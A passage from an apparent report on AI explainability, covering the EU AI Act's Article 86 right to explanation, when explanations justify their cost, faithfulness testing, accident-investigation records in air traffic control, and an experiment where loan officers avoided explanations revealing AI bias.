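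In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It also warned that operators may "over-trust or under-trust" a system; Article 14 does not mention under-trust.

### Explanations for challenging a decision

The experiments in earlier sections provide only modest evidence that explanations help operators make better decisions. But some arguments for requiring explanations don't depend on operators' performance. A person harmed by a decision may need to know why it was made in order to challenge it, and some philosophers defend a separate moral duty to give reasons.

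Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of an AI system, for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

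A bank might refuse a loan because its records list an applicant's income as €14,000 instead of €41,000. The loan officer would have no reason to doubt the refusal, since it fits the recorded income. But the applicant would spot the error if told that low income was the main reason. An experiment that tested only whether explanations improve loan officers' judgement would not measure this benefit.

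How much the bank has to reveal is less clear. It might say only that the system rated the applicant as high-risk and that an employee relied on the rating. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. The bank's statement would not allow that. If courts agree with BEUC, the bank will need to know why the system gave the rating, so the applicant's right would in practice require an explanation for the operator too.

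The starting date of Article 86 is uncertain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, but that entry predates the amendment.

### When an explanation is worth its cost

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, set out three conditions under which society expects a decision-maker to explain a decision. The decision must affect someone else, knowing whether it was wrong must be useful, and someone must have reason to suspect an error. A surprising result can provide that reason, as in their example of a self-driving car that suddenly leaves the road with no traffic or obstacle in sight. On this view, a duty to explain makes more sense for counterintuitive decisions than for routine ones.

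What the law usually needs to know is whether a particular factor affected the result, and a developer can find this out without following the model's inner workings. Let ŷ be the system's decision about a case, and ỹ the decision that the explanation implies. The explanation is faithful if

ỹ = ŷ

for the case itself and for slightly changed versions of it. Suppose a bank explains a refusal by an income below €20,000. A tester can make 100 copies of the application with slightly different details and compare what the explanation predicts with what the system decides. If the two match in 94 copies, the explanation is 94% faithful nearby. The test doesn't show whether the system is right, and an accurate description of the false asthma rule would pass it.

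Because developers can measure faithfulness, Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulators could require explanations only for a certain proportion of decisions or in certain contexts. The system could then use more complex logic in the few cases that need it. But those cases may well include the ones that surprise operators most, so a proportional quota could exempt the decisions people most want explained. Requiring explanations in specific contexts would avoid this problem more easily.

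Explanations also have drawbacks. Building a system that provides them takes engineering work, which small companies can less easily afford. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare this to medicine, where new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but experienced ones don't, because the time would be better spent on patients. A requirement might also make a system reject solutions that nobody can express in human terms. Even if it doesn't, the person in charge may choose a worse option because it has a "more appealing—or legally defensible—explanation".

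Fear of blame could lead operators to reject good but counterintuitive advice even when they believe it. A doctor who follows the usual treatment and loses a patient can point to the guidelines, while one who follows an AI's unusual advice has to defend that choice.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues see two alternatives to explanation. Statistics can show that a system reduces accidents or treats one group unfairly, but can't settle who was at fault in a particular case. Mathematical guarantees can settle this, but only for problems that people can specify completely, such as encryption. The law also doesn't always need an explanation. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for an injury caused by a badly designed product, regardless of how it arrived at the design. For now, Doshi-Velez and colleagues would hold AI systems to the same standard of explanation as people.

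### Investigating accidents

Suppose the controller accepts the northbound turn, and the two aircraft pass only 3 miles apart. Investigators will want to know whether the system chose badly or had the wrong speed for one of the aircraft. They can't learn this from the message about the third aircraft. EASA therefore asks developers to record the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the operator in enough detail to reconstruct what happened. The records are intended for official safety investigations, which aim to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame.

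If investigators have good records and the same version of the system, they can run it again with the correct speed and see whether it still recommends the turn, which is impossible with a human decision-maker. Doshi-Velez and colleagues count this reproducibility as an advantage of AI because people often give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions. The developer has to plan for it, since a system that discards its data can't be examined later. But this kind of explanation takes none of the controller's attention and doesn't restrict what the system may recommend.

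### Operators who prefer not to know

Rules that make explanations available assume that operators will look at them. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this assumption with people who acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, the 2,512 participants saw borrowers in pairs, one with a predicted default risk below 10% and the other above 90%. Participants could look at an explanation before deciding, and some, chosen at random, earned a higher bonus if the borrower repaid.

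When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. Participants who simply disliked reading would presumably have avoided those versions too, so the result supports Chan's view that they were choosing not to learn about the AI's bias.

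The experiment tested online participants, not professional loan officers. Professionals might face audits or lawsuits for ignoring discrimination, but they can also have much more money at stake, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would look more or less often.

A second experiment found that people undervalued explanations even when the explanations added to what they knew and made them more accurate. Chan attributes this to people not thinking through what they would do after each possible explanation. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant has just found a job. If the explanation for a high-risk rating is unemployment, the officer should probably approve the loan. If it is a history of unpaid debts, the new job matters less. The officer has to imagine both answers in advance to see that the explanation is worth reading.

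These results count against showing explanations of lending decisions only on request. A bank could display them automatically, or show them to a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on repayment. An air traffic controller with two converging aircraft has no comparable motive to avoid reading the reason for a turn, and has too little time to read an unneeded explanation. EASA's option of providing further detail on request therefore suits air traffic control better than lending.
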